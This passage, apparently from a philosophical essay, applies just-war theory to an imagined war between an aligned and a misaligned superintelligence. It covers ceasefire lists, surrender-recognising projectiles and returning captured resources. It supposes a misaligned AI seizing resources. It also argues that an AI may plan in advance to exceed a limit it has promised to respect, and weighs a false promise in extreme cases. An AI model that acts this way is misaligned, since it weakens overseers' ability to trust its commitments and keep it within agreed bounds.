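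McMahan considers whether it is bad faith to plan for exceeding a limit you have just promised to respect. He thinks such plans can be sensible, as when an operator learns to repair a switch that will probably never fail. Here they are unavoidable, because new orders would take millions of years to arrive. But the aligned side should write the plan while it is still calm, and should specify what evidence would permit an extension and how many extensions there can be.

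Weapons that can change course are much better than beams. If the misaligned side broadcasts its surrender, every projectile will receive the signal before impact, because the signal travels faster than the projectile. Those almost at their targets may not have time to turn aside, but the rest can. The aligned side should therefore build projectiles that recognise an agreed surrender signal, and tell its rival what the signal is. Because an enemy could fake surrender, each projectile should also check on its approach whether the rival has dismantled its launchers. It should also turn aside if it finds a city of innocent minds where it expected a weapon. This gives a great deal of discretion to a machine that nobody can correct, so the aligned side would need the same evidence about the projectile's values as about its own.

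A ceasefire must include a list of every weapon already launched, with its course, so that the other side can get out of the way, and both sides must be able to believe the list. Moellendorf follows Grotius in holding that a promise to an enemy is binding even if it was made out of fear. He would allow an exception only in extreme cases, such as when a false promise would stop a genocide. If a superintelligence used that exception even once, its rivals might not believe it for the next billion years.

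Moellendorf also defends Lazar's principle that winning a war gives the victor no right to keep what it took. Rodin objects that this would make negotiation impossible, since every peace settlement partly reflects who was winning. But the aligned side can itself promise to follow the principle, which would make surrender less frightening for the rival. If the aligned side went to war for the stolen 0.1 and holds part of the rival's lawful 0.4 when the fighting stops, it should give that part back.
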